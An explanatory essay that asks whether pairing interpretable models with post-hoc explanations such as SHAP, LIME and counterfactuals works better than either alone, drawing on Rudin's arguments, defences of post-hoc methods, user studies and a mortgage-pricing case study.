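# Whether combining interpretable models with post-hoc explanations works better than using either alone

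## What the two approaches are and how they can be combined

Interpretable machine learning, also called explainable AI, is the study of how to make the predictions of statistical models understandable to people. A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a score or a category, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, whether a pupil will drop out of school, or whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers fit these models to records of past cases, often tables with one row per person and one column per feature. Most of the evidence on combining the two approaches comes from such tables rather than from images or text.

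A developer can make a prediction understandable either by choosing a model that people can read or by training any model and then running a second procedure that explains it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call these model-based and post-hoc interpretation. Researchers mostly present them as alternatives, but a lender or a hospital can use both. Whether the combination works better than either alone depends on which approach one adds to the other and how one measures "better".

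### One applicant, two models

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score and lends to those who reach 50. (All the numbers in this case are invented.) The lender knows three things about each applicant and uses this formula:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income in thousands of pounds − 12 × payments missed in the past two years − 0.4 × debt as a percentage of income

An applicant who earns £32,000, has missed one payment and owes 20% of her income scores 50 + 16 − 12 − 8 = 46, and the lender refuses her. The loan officer can see why she was refused and how the formula scores everyone else, since a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 12 points.

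This is an interpretable model, a model whose whole computation a person can read. Short rule lists and shallow decision trees are other examples. Some authors call such models "white-box" or "glass-box". The formula is also an additive model, which means it sums one function per feature, so the lender can plot each feature's effect separately. Here the three functions are straight lines, but in other additive models they are curves. Whether a model is readable depends on its size and on who is reading it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can comprehend a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, even if they can inspect every weight.

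Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a random forest, which averages the outputs of several hundred decision trees. The forest gives the same applicant a score of 41. The lender could print out every tree, but no one could follow how her three features lead to that number. The forest is a black box, which here means a model too complex for a person to follow from input to output. (Some authors also use the term for a simple model that its owner keeps secret.) To explain the score, the lender runs another program that produces a bar chart. The average applicant scores 52, and the chart attributes −9 points to this applicant's missed payment, −4 to her income and +2 to her modest debt, which brings 52 down to 41.

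The chart is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. It looks much like the arithmetic under the formula, and it is easy to read too much into it. The −12 in the formula means that each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 12 points, but the −9 in the chart does not show how much a second missed payment would lower her score, or how much a missed payment would lower the next applicant's.

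### Kinds of post-hoc explanation

The bar chart is a local explanation because it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. For instance, a partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Neither kind can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature can matter a great deal to a model overall but hardly at all near a particular case, or the reverse.

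*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method behind charts like the one above. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. It does this using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The features' shares always add up to the whole difference.

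LIME, proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one input and reports that model's weights. For the refused applicant, LIME would generate many altered versions of her data, have the forest score them, give more weight to those most like hers, and fit a short linear formula to the results. The formula might show that, near this applicant, each missed payment lowers the score by about 14. It won't necessarily give her the same score as the forest does.

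A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person whose income was £30,000 and who was refused a loan, but would have received it with an income of £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they add that offering several different changes may help the person more than offering only the smallest, because some circumstances are easier to change than others. A counterfactual explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts, without describing the model's internal logic.

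A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. The developer trains it on the complex model's predictions instead of the true outcomes, so a small decision tree could learn to reproduce the forest's loan scores. These surrogates are global, while LIME builds a local one for each case. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree matches the model it imitates, and advises practitioners always to measure the error between the two.

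### Three hybrid workflows

A hybrid workflow combines an interpretable model with post-hoc explanations or a black box. The term covers three fairly different arrangements.

In an explained interpretable model, the interpretable model makes every prediction and the developer adds post-hoc explanations. The lender keeps the formula and also gives the refused applicant a SHAP chart, or tells her that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. For decisions where lives or critical operations are at stake, Hall recommends combining white-box models with post-hoc explanation, debugging and checks for unequal impact on different groups. One objection is that a simple model doesn't need a separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and they offer their method for models too complex to serve as their own explanation.

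A paired model combines a black box, which makes the predictions, with an interpretable model. The interpretable model can be a surrogate that approximates the black box, or a separate model of the same outcomes that serves as a comparison. If the formula gives 46 and the forest gives 70, for example, the loan officer has a reason to check the case again. Hall's example is close to a paired model. He trained a boosted ensemble of decision trees to predict default among credit card customers, then fitted a surrogate tree only three levels deep to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 86% of the variance in the ensemble's output and showed the customer's most recent repayment status as the main factor. Hall describes the ensemble as interpretable because he constrained it so that predicted risk can only rise, or only fall, as any one feature increases. This constraint is useful, but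 the ensemble took 100 rounds of training with trees up to 15 levels deep, and no person can read the result, so his example bears more on pairing than on the explained white-box model he recommends.

A routed model divides the cases. A gate sends each input either to an interpretable model or to a black box, and whichever receives the input makes the prediction. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define it with a region Ω of possible inputs, an interpretable model h_s and a complex model h_c:

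prediction for x = h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise

They reason that many cases are easy and don't need a complex model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short example that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The rules predict no if the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, yes if he has more than five and is between 24 and 30, and no if he has one to three and is at least 30. Everyone else goes to a random forest. The rules therefore both make predictions and determine which cases the random forest handles.

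The fraction of inputs that a routed model sends to its interpretable part is its transparency share. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) uses the same measure, giving a stand-alone interpretable model a share of one and a black box a share of zero. The share is an average, so it doesn't show which people get explanations. A defendant covered by a rule gets a complete account of his prediction, but one whom the gate sends to the black box gets none unless someone adds a post-hoc explanation. Jabbar Zare and colleagues found substantial gaps between demographic groups in who received a readable decision at intermediate shares, where both parts of the model handle a substantial portion of the inputs.

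Authors use the word "hybrid" for all three workflows. Ferry and colleagues reserve it for the routed kind, while others apply it to a black box with a surrogate or to a readable model with SHAP charts. Readers who see a claim that hybrid models match the accuracy of black boxes therefore need to check which kind the author tested. If a routed model matches a random forest, the result concerns dividing cases between two predictors and doesn't show whether a chart beside a formula helps a loan officer.

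### Four yardsticks

Accuracy is how often a model's predictions are right on cases it did not train on. Adding an explanation does not change a model's predictions, so an explained interpretable model is exactly as accurate as the same model without the explanation, and a paired model is as accurate as its black box. Only routing produces a new set of predictions. An explanation can change the accuracy of a person who decides with the model's help, but that is a separate quantity.

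Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The loan formula explains its own scores with perfect fidelity. For a surrogate or a LIME explanation, the developer has to measure fidelity, which can vary from case to case within one model. Hall ran LIME on three predictions of a model he had trained on simulated data. LIME's local formulas accounted for 72%, 57% and 40% of the variance in the model's nearby outputs, and for the middle case the formula returned 0.47 where the model predicted 0.30.

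Researchers must measure objective and perceived understanding separately. They measure objective understanding with tasks. In the most common task, forward simulation, participants look at an input and predict the model's output. Other tasks ask them to alter an input until the output changes, or to pick out the cases the model will get wrong. Perceived understanding is what people report when a questionnaire asks whether they understand the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, reports that the two measures often give different results. Explanations tend to raise perceived understanding but have mixed effects on objective understanding, so a study that reports only questionnaire answers is weak evidence that anybody learned how the model works.

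Appropriate reliance means following the model's prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Many studies record only how often people agree with the model, which can mislead. If a model is right on 80 of 100 loan decisions, an officer who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions. A colleague who follows 75 of the 80 right predictions and overrides 12 of the 20 wrong ones agrees with the model only 83% of the time but makes 87 correct decisions. Rong and colleagues describe the two failures as overtrust, a high rate of agreement with wrong predictions, and undertrust, a low rate of agreement with right ones.

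### What a fair test needs

To test whether an interpretable model with post-hoc explanations works better than either approach alone, researchers have to compare an interpretable model and a black box, each with and without explanations. In this two-by-two design, they have to use the same task and measure for all four conditions and assign participants at random.

Leaving out one cell does more damage than it might seem. Suppose a study measures forward simulation and reports the percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly (the scores are invented):

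| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 50 | 62 |
| Interpretable model | 74 | not tested |

The study supports the conclusions that explanations improve people's predictions of the black box's outputs by 12 points, and that people predict the interpretable model's outputs better than those of the black box even with its explanation. It doesn't support any conclusion about the combination, because the table has no score for the interpretable model with an explanation. A score of 80 would mean that the combination beats both approaches alone, 74 that the explanation adds nothing to a model people can already read, and 68 that the explanation does harm, perhaps because participants attended to the chart and neglected the formula. The three scores in the table fit all of these possibilities equally well.

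The combination would score 86, which is 74 plus the 12 points, if an explanation helped people who can read the model as much as it helps people who can't, but whether it does is in dispute. The combination works better than either approach alone if it scores above 74, the higher of their two scores. A gain of six points over the plain interpretable model would therefore be enough, even though that is half of what the explanation adds to the black box.

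Another shortcut compares the explained interpretable model with an unexplained black box. With 80 in the last cell, that comparison shows a gain of 30 points, but 24 of them come from the choice of model, not the explanation.

Existing studies rarely compare the combination with each approach alone. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes comparison with a no-explanation condition as a common method, but such a comparison usually covers only one type of model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment of this type, in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray than when they had the black box alone. That result concerns explanations of a black box that works on images. When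 Rong and colleagues sort the papers in their survey by type of model and type of explanation, eight papers appear under local feature-based explanations of white-box models, against more than two dozen for black boxes. Counterfactual explanations appear only with black boxes, and only three papers appear under both types of model. Even the white-box entries may overstate how often the two approaches have been combined, because the survey counts a linear model's own weights as an explanation, and showing people the weights is showing them the model.

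A two-by-two design may also lack the cells needed to test the combination. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants saw a linear model of apartment prices with either two or eight features, and with its coefficients either visible or hidden; another group saw no model. The "black box" was the linear model with hidden coefficients. Hiding them did not change the predictions, so any difference between the visible and hidden conditions came from what participants could see. If a study instead compared a random forest with a formula, the forest might be more accurate, and people who used it might make better decisions for that reason. Researchers can guard against this by choosing equally accurate models or by showing participants only cases on which the two models agree. But the 2018 study did not include a post-hoc explanation in any cell, so it cannot settle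 whether one helps.

The other two workflows need different comparisons. A paired model has to outperform both its black box with an ordinary post-hoc explanation, such as SHAP, and the interpretable model alone. For a routed model, the baselines are the black box alone and the interpretable model alone, where the share of cases handled by the interpretable model is zero or one. A routed model is more accurate than either alone only if it outperforms both at some share in between. If it only matches the black box while handling, say, half the cases by readable rules, it is more transparent but no more accurate. That may be well worth having, but the black box still handles the cases of the people in the other half.

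## The arguments for using one approach alone

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for using interpretable models alone in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box is wrong for some inputs, that these errors matter when the stakes are high, and that developers can usually find an interpretable model that is about as accurate. If she is right, a court or hospital that explains a black box gets unreliable explanations and usually little or no extra accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen et al., 2021) states as a principle that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions if possible, instead of explaining black boxes.

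### Why an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong

Rudin argues that if an explanation gave the same output as the black box for every input, it could replace the black box. Since people can read the explanation, the original model would then have been interpretable too. An explanation of a real black box must therefore differ from it for some inputs.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from the model for at least one input. He measures the complexity of a function f by K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Let f be the model and g a simpler explanation, so that K(g) < K(f). If g matched f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

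The proof shows only that there is at least one mismatch, which may be tiny or concern an applicant who will never exist. Rao separates the worst error over all inputs from the average error over the inputs that occur in practice, and an explanation with a large worst error can still have a very small average error. K(f) also measures the length of the shortest possible program, not the length of the model as written, so a forest of several hundred trees might have a short, exact equivalent that nobody has found.

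Rudin's second complaint about fidelity is that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computes without it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. A defendant told that the model predicted his arrest because he is black may therefore have been misinformed, even if the explanation predicts his score correctly. She prefers to call such approximations summaries of predictions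 rather than explanations.

### Why the errors matter

If an explanation method agrees with the black box 90% of the time, about 100 of 1,000 refused loan applicants would get an explanation that doesn't match the model, and neither the applicants nor the loan officer could tell which 100. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations and so can't trust the black box either.

That conclusion is too strong, since doctors sensibly use tests with known error rates. Her point about troubleshooting is more persuasive. If an explanation looks odd, the officer doesn't know whether the black box or the explanation is wrong, so the lender has two models to debug instead of one.

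People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a form with five entries, the chance is about 5%.

Reading a model can also reveal problems in the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the standard example, Caruana and colleagues' 2015 additive model of pneumonia deaths. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia, but hospitals had treated these patients aggressively, so more of them had survived. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed treatment might have sent asthma patients home. A black box could learn the same pattern,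 and testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those records share the pattern.

Rudin limits this part of her argument to decisions with serious consequences. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction. It notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one wrong answer may be too many. Rudin, Chen and colleagues say advertising probably doesn't need interpretable models, and neither do tasks in which a person can check and correct the output.

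### Why an interpretable model is usually available

A hospital might reasonably accept flawed explanations if black boxes were much more accurate than interpretable models. Rudin denies that black boxes usually have such an advantage, and gives a mathematical reason based on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. The name comes from a phrase used by the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well.

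Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the Rashomon set, the set of models with about the same accuracy, should contain readable ones. Many outcomes are noisy. For example, two defendants with the same age and record may behave differently after release, so no model can predict both correctly from those facts. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which pushes developers towards simpler ones. It also leaves many models with about the same accuracy. If the Rashomon set is large, it contains neighbourhoods of similar functions. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones, so a neighbourhood around a complex model is likely to contain a simpler model that is also accurate and is easier to read.

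Under this argument, an accurate interpretable model is likely to exist but not guaranteed, because the argument depends on there being enough noise and on simple functions being able to approximate the complex ones. Even if such a model exists, Rudin concedes that finding it can take considerable computation and expertise, and that many organisations don't have analysts who can do it. Some of the computational problems have become easier. The CORELS algorithm searches for the rule list with the best balance of accuracy and length, and on one set of Florida criminal records it found the optimal list in under a minute.

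The resulting model predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if he is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if he has more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a court doesn't need a secret score, but it is weaker evidence that a court doesn't need a complex model such as a random forest.

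Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes, and her own team won a prize with an additive model. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did. She therefore thinks comparisons on fixed datasets understate the value of interpretable models.

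By 2025 Rudin had stated the limits of her claim more precisely. She says that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes, but grants that extremely complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. The Rashomon argument hardly applies to those tasks because the right answer is rarely a matter of chance. For example, chance does not determine whether a photograph contains a chair. Even for tabular data, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cautions that the accuracy claim "must be tested, not assumed".

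Rudin's proposals for regulators would make whoever wants to use a black box responsible for testing whether an interpretable model is as accurate. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule would be useful even to somebody who doubts her third premise, because it would force developers to try interpretable models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* claims that most people who use machine learning never try them.

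### What this implies for combining the two

Rudin, Chen and colleagues write in a footnote that sparse trees and linear models don't need post-hoc explanations such as SHAP or LIME, because people can already see which variables these models use and how they use them.

The lender's formula from the previous section illustrates their point. The refused applicant scored 46 and needed four more points. She can work out from the formula that an income of £40,000, debts of 10% of her income, or a record without missed payments would each have been enough. A counterfactual explanation that mentions only income gives her just one of these options, which she could already find from the formula. Rudin adds that the lender can't know in advance which change would be easiest for her, and that she may misjudge this herself.

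Rudin's premises can support a harsher conclusion than she states, that adding an explanation to a readable model is redundant at best and misleading at worst. If the explanation is simpler than the model, it must differ from the model somewhere. A refused applicant would then have two accounts of the decision, the model itself and a less accurate explanation. But this argument only applies to explanations that approximate the model, such as LIME's local formula. A correctly computed counterfactual is a true statement about the model, even if it adds little.

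Her argument counts against paired models when a black box makes the decisions and a surrogate explains them, since staff would again have two models to troubleshoot. But she accepts that black boxes can be useful during development, for example as a baseline. A lender could train a random forest, find that the formula is just as accurate, and discard the forest. By the same reasoning, a routed model is acceptable for people whose cases are decided by the rules, but it has all the original problems for everyone else.

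### The objection from local explanations

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations of the whole model. A SHAP chart or a counterfactual explains the result for one applicant, and a simple explanation can be correct for one case even if none is correct for every case. Rao shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate within their region. Rudin herself describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds. An applicant who meets one of them, such as having a recent missed payment and a high share of delinquent accounts, needs to see only that condition. It explains the refusal completely and exactly, although the full model might run to several pages.

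Rudin can argue that a short reason given by a readable model comes straight from the model's own computation. With a black box, a customer can't see where the explanation stops being accurate. A correct explanation may also leave out the part that matters. Her example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but not why it scored one label higher than the other.

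The reply is good, but it changes the objection from one about false explanations to one about incomplete ones. Unlike a false explanation, which is defective for every reader, an incomplete one may still be useful, depending on what the reader wants to do with it. Logic alone can't determine how often incomplete explanations are useful.

### The case for explaining a black box

Post-hoc explanations work with any model, so a developer can choose the most accurate one and explain it later. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) attributes their appeal to this flexibility but notes that researchers still dispute their usefulness. The philosophers Hatherley and colleagues give the fullest recent defence, in the context of medicine. They argue that post-hoc explanations can be worth having even if critics are right that the explanations only approximate the model. They don't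 oppose interpretable models or claim that explanations solve every problem with black boxes.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a partial explanation can help a doctor predict how a system's output would change if a patient's data changed. A doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the system, even if she knows nothing about its internal computations. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. They also return to the study in which highlighted X-rays helped radiologists identify lung lesions. The people who saw the highlighting were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, so on that task the explanations improved judgement instead of merely encouraging agreement.

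Hatherley and colleagues also compare post-hoc explanations with those of human experts. A doctor's account of her diagnosis often doesn't match the reasoning that led her to it, yet patients and colleagues rely on that account. Human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. This comparison shows that critics should hold people and machines to the same standard, but it doesn't show that either kind of explanation meets a good standard. Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to reduce overconfidence, such as requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation.

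Critics also object that an explanation of how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output is correct. Hatherley and colleagues agree, and propose also telling clinicians who designed the system, what data it was trained on, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. This is sensible, but much of the justification for trusting the output then comes from the evidence about reliability, which a hospital could supply without a post-hoc explanation.

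*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc methods as tools for science. Oh argues that scientists can learn from approximate explanations, just as they learn from idealised models they know to be partly false, if they keep track of the limits and test what the explanations suggest. His main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers trained neural networks on images of the tissue and used post-hoc methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied more on nerve structures and two less-studied cell types than on the insulin-producing cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. The explanations also pointed to fat cells, so the researchers measured how far these were from clusters of hormone-producing cells and found that the distance was shorter in patients with diabetes.

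Oh adds that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so somebody who accepts its imperfect fit should not reject an explanation merely because it fits a black box imperfectly. But the two errors can add up. Let d measure the distance between two functions, and let f be the real relationship, h the black box and p its explanation. Then:

d(f, p) ≤ d(f, h) + d(h, p)

A reader of an interpretable model has to contend only with that model's error about the world, while a reader of a post-hoc explanation has to contend with the black box's error and any error the explanation adds. The explanation is certain to be the better guide to the world only if the black box's advantage in accuracy is larger than that added error. In the diabetes study, the researchers could check their explanations against the tissue, but a borrower who is refused a loan can't test the bank's explanation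 by experiment. Oh limits his defence to scientific discovery, and acknowledges that it relies on one case study and that it doesn't provide a way to measure whether an explanation is close enough.

### Unknown mechanisms and lost accuracy

Another argument common in medicine, though Hatherley and colleagues don't rely on it, is that clinicians already accept effective tools even when nobody understands how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and their patients were right to take it. Oh gives this view a philosophical basis. On some accounts of knowledge, a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can explain how the process works.

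The comparison with drugs has limits. Regulators now require trials before they approve a drug, but Rudin, Chen and colleagues point out that some fertility clinics use black boxes to select embryos without any randomised trial. New equipment at a hospital can also make a model less accurate, but it doesn't change a drug. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of machine. A model like this can do well at one hospital and badly at the next. The comparison also weakens the case for post-hoc explanations, because if proven reliability is enough, a hospital can use the black box without explaining it.

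The other argument is that giving up accuracy for interpretability harms patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 patients at a hospital have a dangerous infection. With the same number of false alarms, a black box detects 90% of the infections and an interpretable model detects 87%. If the hospital chooses the interpretable model, it misses 15 more patients.

This argument is right if the gap is real. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. But a small advantage on past records may not carry over to patients. The pneumonia model's false lesson about asthma, for example, would have looked accurate on those records. An explained black box also has to keep its advantage once doctors start using it. *Data over dialogue* (2025),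 which also concerns medicine, says that post-hoc explanations ease some worries about opacity without requiring a less accurate model, but concludes that they are too limited to settle the dispute.

### A direct comparison

Few experiments compare the two approaches. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan. He assigned 100 people to each of four groups. One group saw no explanation, and another saw the points that an interpretable model gave to each feature. A third saw a Shapley explanation of a neural network, and the fourth saw a counterfactual one. The two models were about equally accurate, and he chose an applicant for whom both gave the same post-hoc explanation, so that differences between the models would not affect the comparison.

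Each participant answered two factual questions on each of three topics. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two.

| What participants saw | Which facts helped or hurt the application | How to change the loan request | What other changes would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Interpretable model's points | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley explanation | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
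| Counterfactual explanation | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The Shapley explanation was best for identifying which facts had helped or hurt, as it is designed to be. It made people more confident that they could change their application successfully, but barely improved their answers about how to do so. Counterfactuals improved those answers but made people worse at predicting the effect of other changes, perhaps because people concentrated on the two features the explanation mentioned. The interpretable model improved performance on all three tasks.

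This supports Rudin and is hard to reconcile with Wang and Yin's finding that explanations help people anticipate a model's outputs. But some of the correct answers were surprising. For example, to improve their chances, participants had to ask for a loan of €3,500 instead of €1,500. Those who could see the points could look this up, while common sense would have misled everyone else. The study used only one imaginary applicant, so the results may reflect these particular questions. Defenders of black boxes can also reply that an equally accurate interpretable model was available here, so the study doesn't show what a hospital should do when there isn't one. John-Mathews accepts that transparent models aren't always possible, for instance in image detection. He also didn't show anyone the points and a post-hoc explanation together.

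Whoever supplies a post-hoc explanation can manipulate it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no single explanation is uniquely correct, so the supplier can choose one that the affected person can't contest.

### The factual questions behind the dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy a patient should give up for a decision that her doctor can check. The rest depends on four factual questions, which also determine whether combining the approaches is worthwhile:

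- Added information: does a post-hoc explanation give people anything that they couldn't get by reading an interpretable model?
- Accuracy: how much, if anything, do developers lose by choosing an interpretable model, and can a combination recover it?
- Understanding: can people predict a model's behaviour better when they have both a readable model and an explanation than when they have only one?
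- Reliance: does having both help people follow correct predictions and override wrong ones, or does it just make them more confident?

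## The arguments for combining them

Hall accepts much of Rudin's case. He warns that explanations can become faulty safeguards for harmful black boxes, and he too prefers interpretable models when the stakes are high. But Rudin sees no need for post-hoc explanations of such models, while Hall adds them, along with debugging and disparate-impact analysis, which checks whether a model's decisions disadvantage one group more than another.

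Hall treats understanding a model and trusting it as related but different goals. Explanations should help people understand how the model works, while debugging and disparate-impact analysis give them grounds for trusting it. A lender could understand every term of a formula and still not know that using it leads to far more refusals for women than for men. Hall also recommends explaining a complex model in several ways, some local and some global, and looking for results they share. In *Toward Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2019), he lists the steps in order: explore the data, set a benchmark, train the model, analyse it with post-hoc methods, review it, deploy it, hear appeals and start again.

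Hall supports this advice with reasons and worked examples, but he does not compare the full combination with an interpretable model used alone. He leaves testing such combinations to future work.

### A worked example with mortgages

Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, carried out most of these steps on 200,000 US mortgages from 2018. Three of the four authors worked at H2O.ai, a company that sells software for building and explaining models. The team predicted which loans were "high-priced", meaning the annual rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above an estimate for similar loans. The models used ten features, including income, property value, the borrower's debt relative to income and the loan's size relative to the property's value. The team also ran the workflow on 100,000 simulated records generated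 from a known formula, so they could check whether the models and explanations found the right features.

They began by training two constrained models, each next to an unconstrained version of itself. One was a monotonic gradient boosting machine, the kind of constrained tree ensemble that Hall used for credit card customers. The team required the predicted chance of a high price to rise with the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios and to fall as income rose. The other was an explainable neural network, which computes:

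prediction = μ + Σₖ γₖ nₖ(βₖ₁x₁ + βₖ₂x₂ + … )

Each nₖ is a small neural network. It takes one number, a weighted sum of the features x, and returns one number, so a person can plot it as a curve. Training pushes many of the weights β and γ towards zero, which is meant to make each curve depend on only a few features.

The table shows each model's accuracy on new cases and its AUC, which measures how well the model ranks cases. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

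| Model | Simulated: accuracy | Simulated: AUC | Mortgages: accuracy | Mortgages: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.795 | 0.828 |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 0.744 | 0.842 | 0.765 | 0.814 |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.865 | 0.871 |
| Neural network, explainable | 0.758 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.868 |

Averaged over eight measures, the constraints worsened the trees' fit by about 3.5% on the mortgage data and the neural network's by about 1%. The team dropped the unconstrained models because they saw no convincing gain in accuracy to justify the risks of a black box.

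The choice between the two constrained models mattered more than the constraints did. On the mortgage data, the models' AUCs differ by 0.054, whereas the constraints lowered AUC by 0.014 for the trees and 0.003 for the neural network. The team suspect that converting the data into a form that neural networks can use made the trees perform worse. But unconstrained trees trained on the unconverted data reached an AUC of only about 0.81, so the conversion probably explains little of the gap.

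The team then drew partial dependence plots for the monotonic trees and added the matching curves for ten individual loans. These plots show whether a model meets its constraints. If the individual curves depart from the average curve, the feature probably interacts with another one. A histogram beside each plot shows where the model had few loans to learn from.

The predictions followed the team's constraints on the two ratios, but the results for property value, which the team had left unconstrained, were less simple. The average prediction rose with property value, although the curves for some loans with low predictions fell or fluctuated. The team suggests that the cause might be an interaction, overfitting or a side effect of the constraints. A model that is prevented from fitting a pattern through one feature may fit it through another. A surrogate tree gave some support for an interaction.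 The property value result is the paper's best evidence for adding explanations to a constrained model, because someone who knew only the constraints would not have expected it.

The formula behind the simulated data contained an interaction between two features, but the curves for the monotonic trees showed no sign of a strong one. The team infer that the model had probably not learned it. With real data, where the formula is unknown, nobody would have known there was an interaction to learn.

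They then applied SHAP to both constrained models. Averaged over all the loans, the SHAP values showed that the trees relied heavily on the loan-to-value ratio, perhaps too heavily in the team's view, and gave little weight to income. The neural network relied on the variables more evenly, which might help explain its better accuracy. The team wanted SHAP values for individual loans mainly so that borrowers could receive reasons for decisions and contest mistakes.

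Finally, they tested for discrimination. They counted a predicted probability of 0.2 or less as the favourable outcome, and divided the share of Black borrowers who received it by the share of white borrowers who did. The ratio was 0.776 for the trees and 0.743 for the neural network. US employment regulators treat a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 as initial evidence of discrimination. For women compared with men, the ratio was 0.948 for the trees and 0.955 for the neural network.

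These findings were the most serious in the study, but they do not support combining the two approaches, because the test requires only the predictions and each borrower's group. The team could have run it on any black-box model. A readable model with SHAP values might have helped them find which features produced the gap between Black and white borrowers, but they left the cause for further review.

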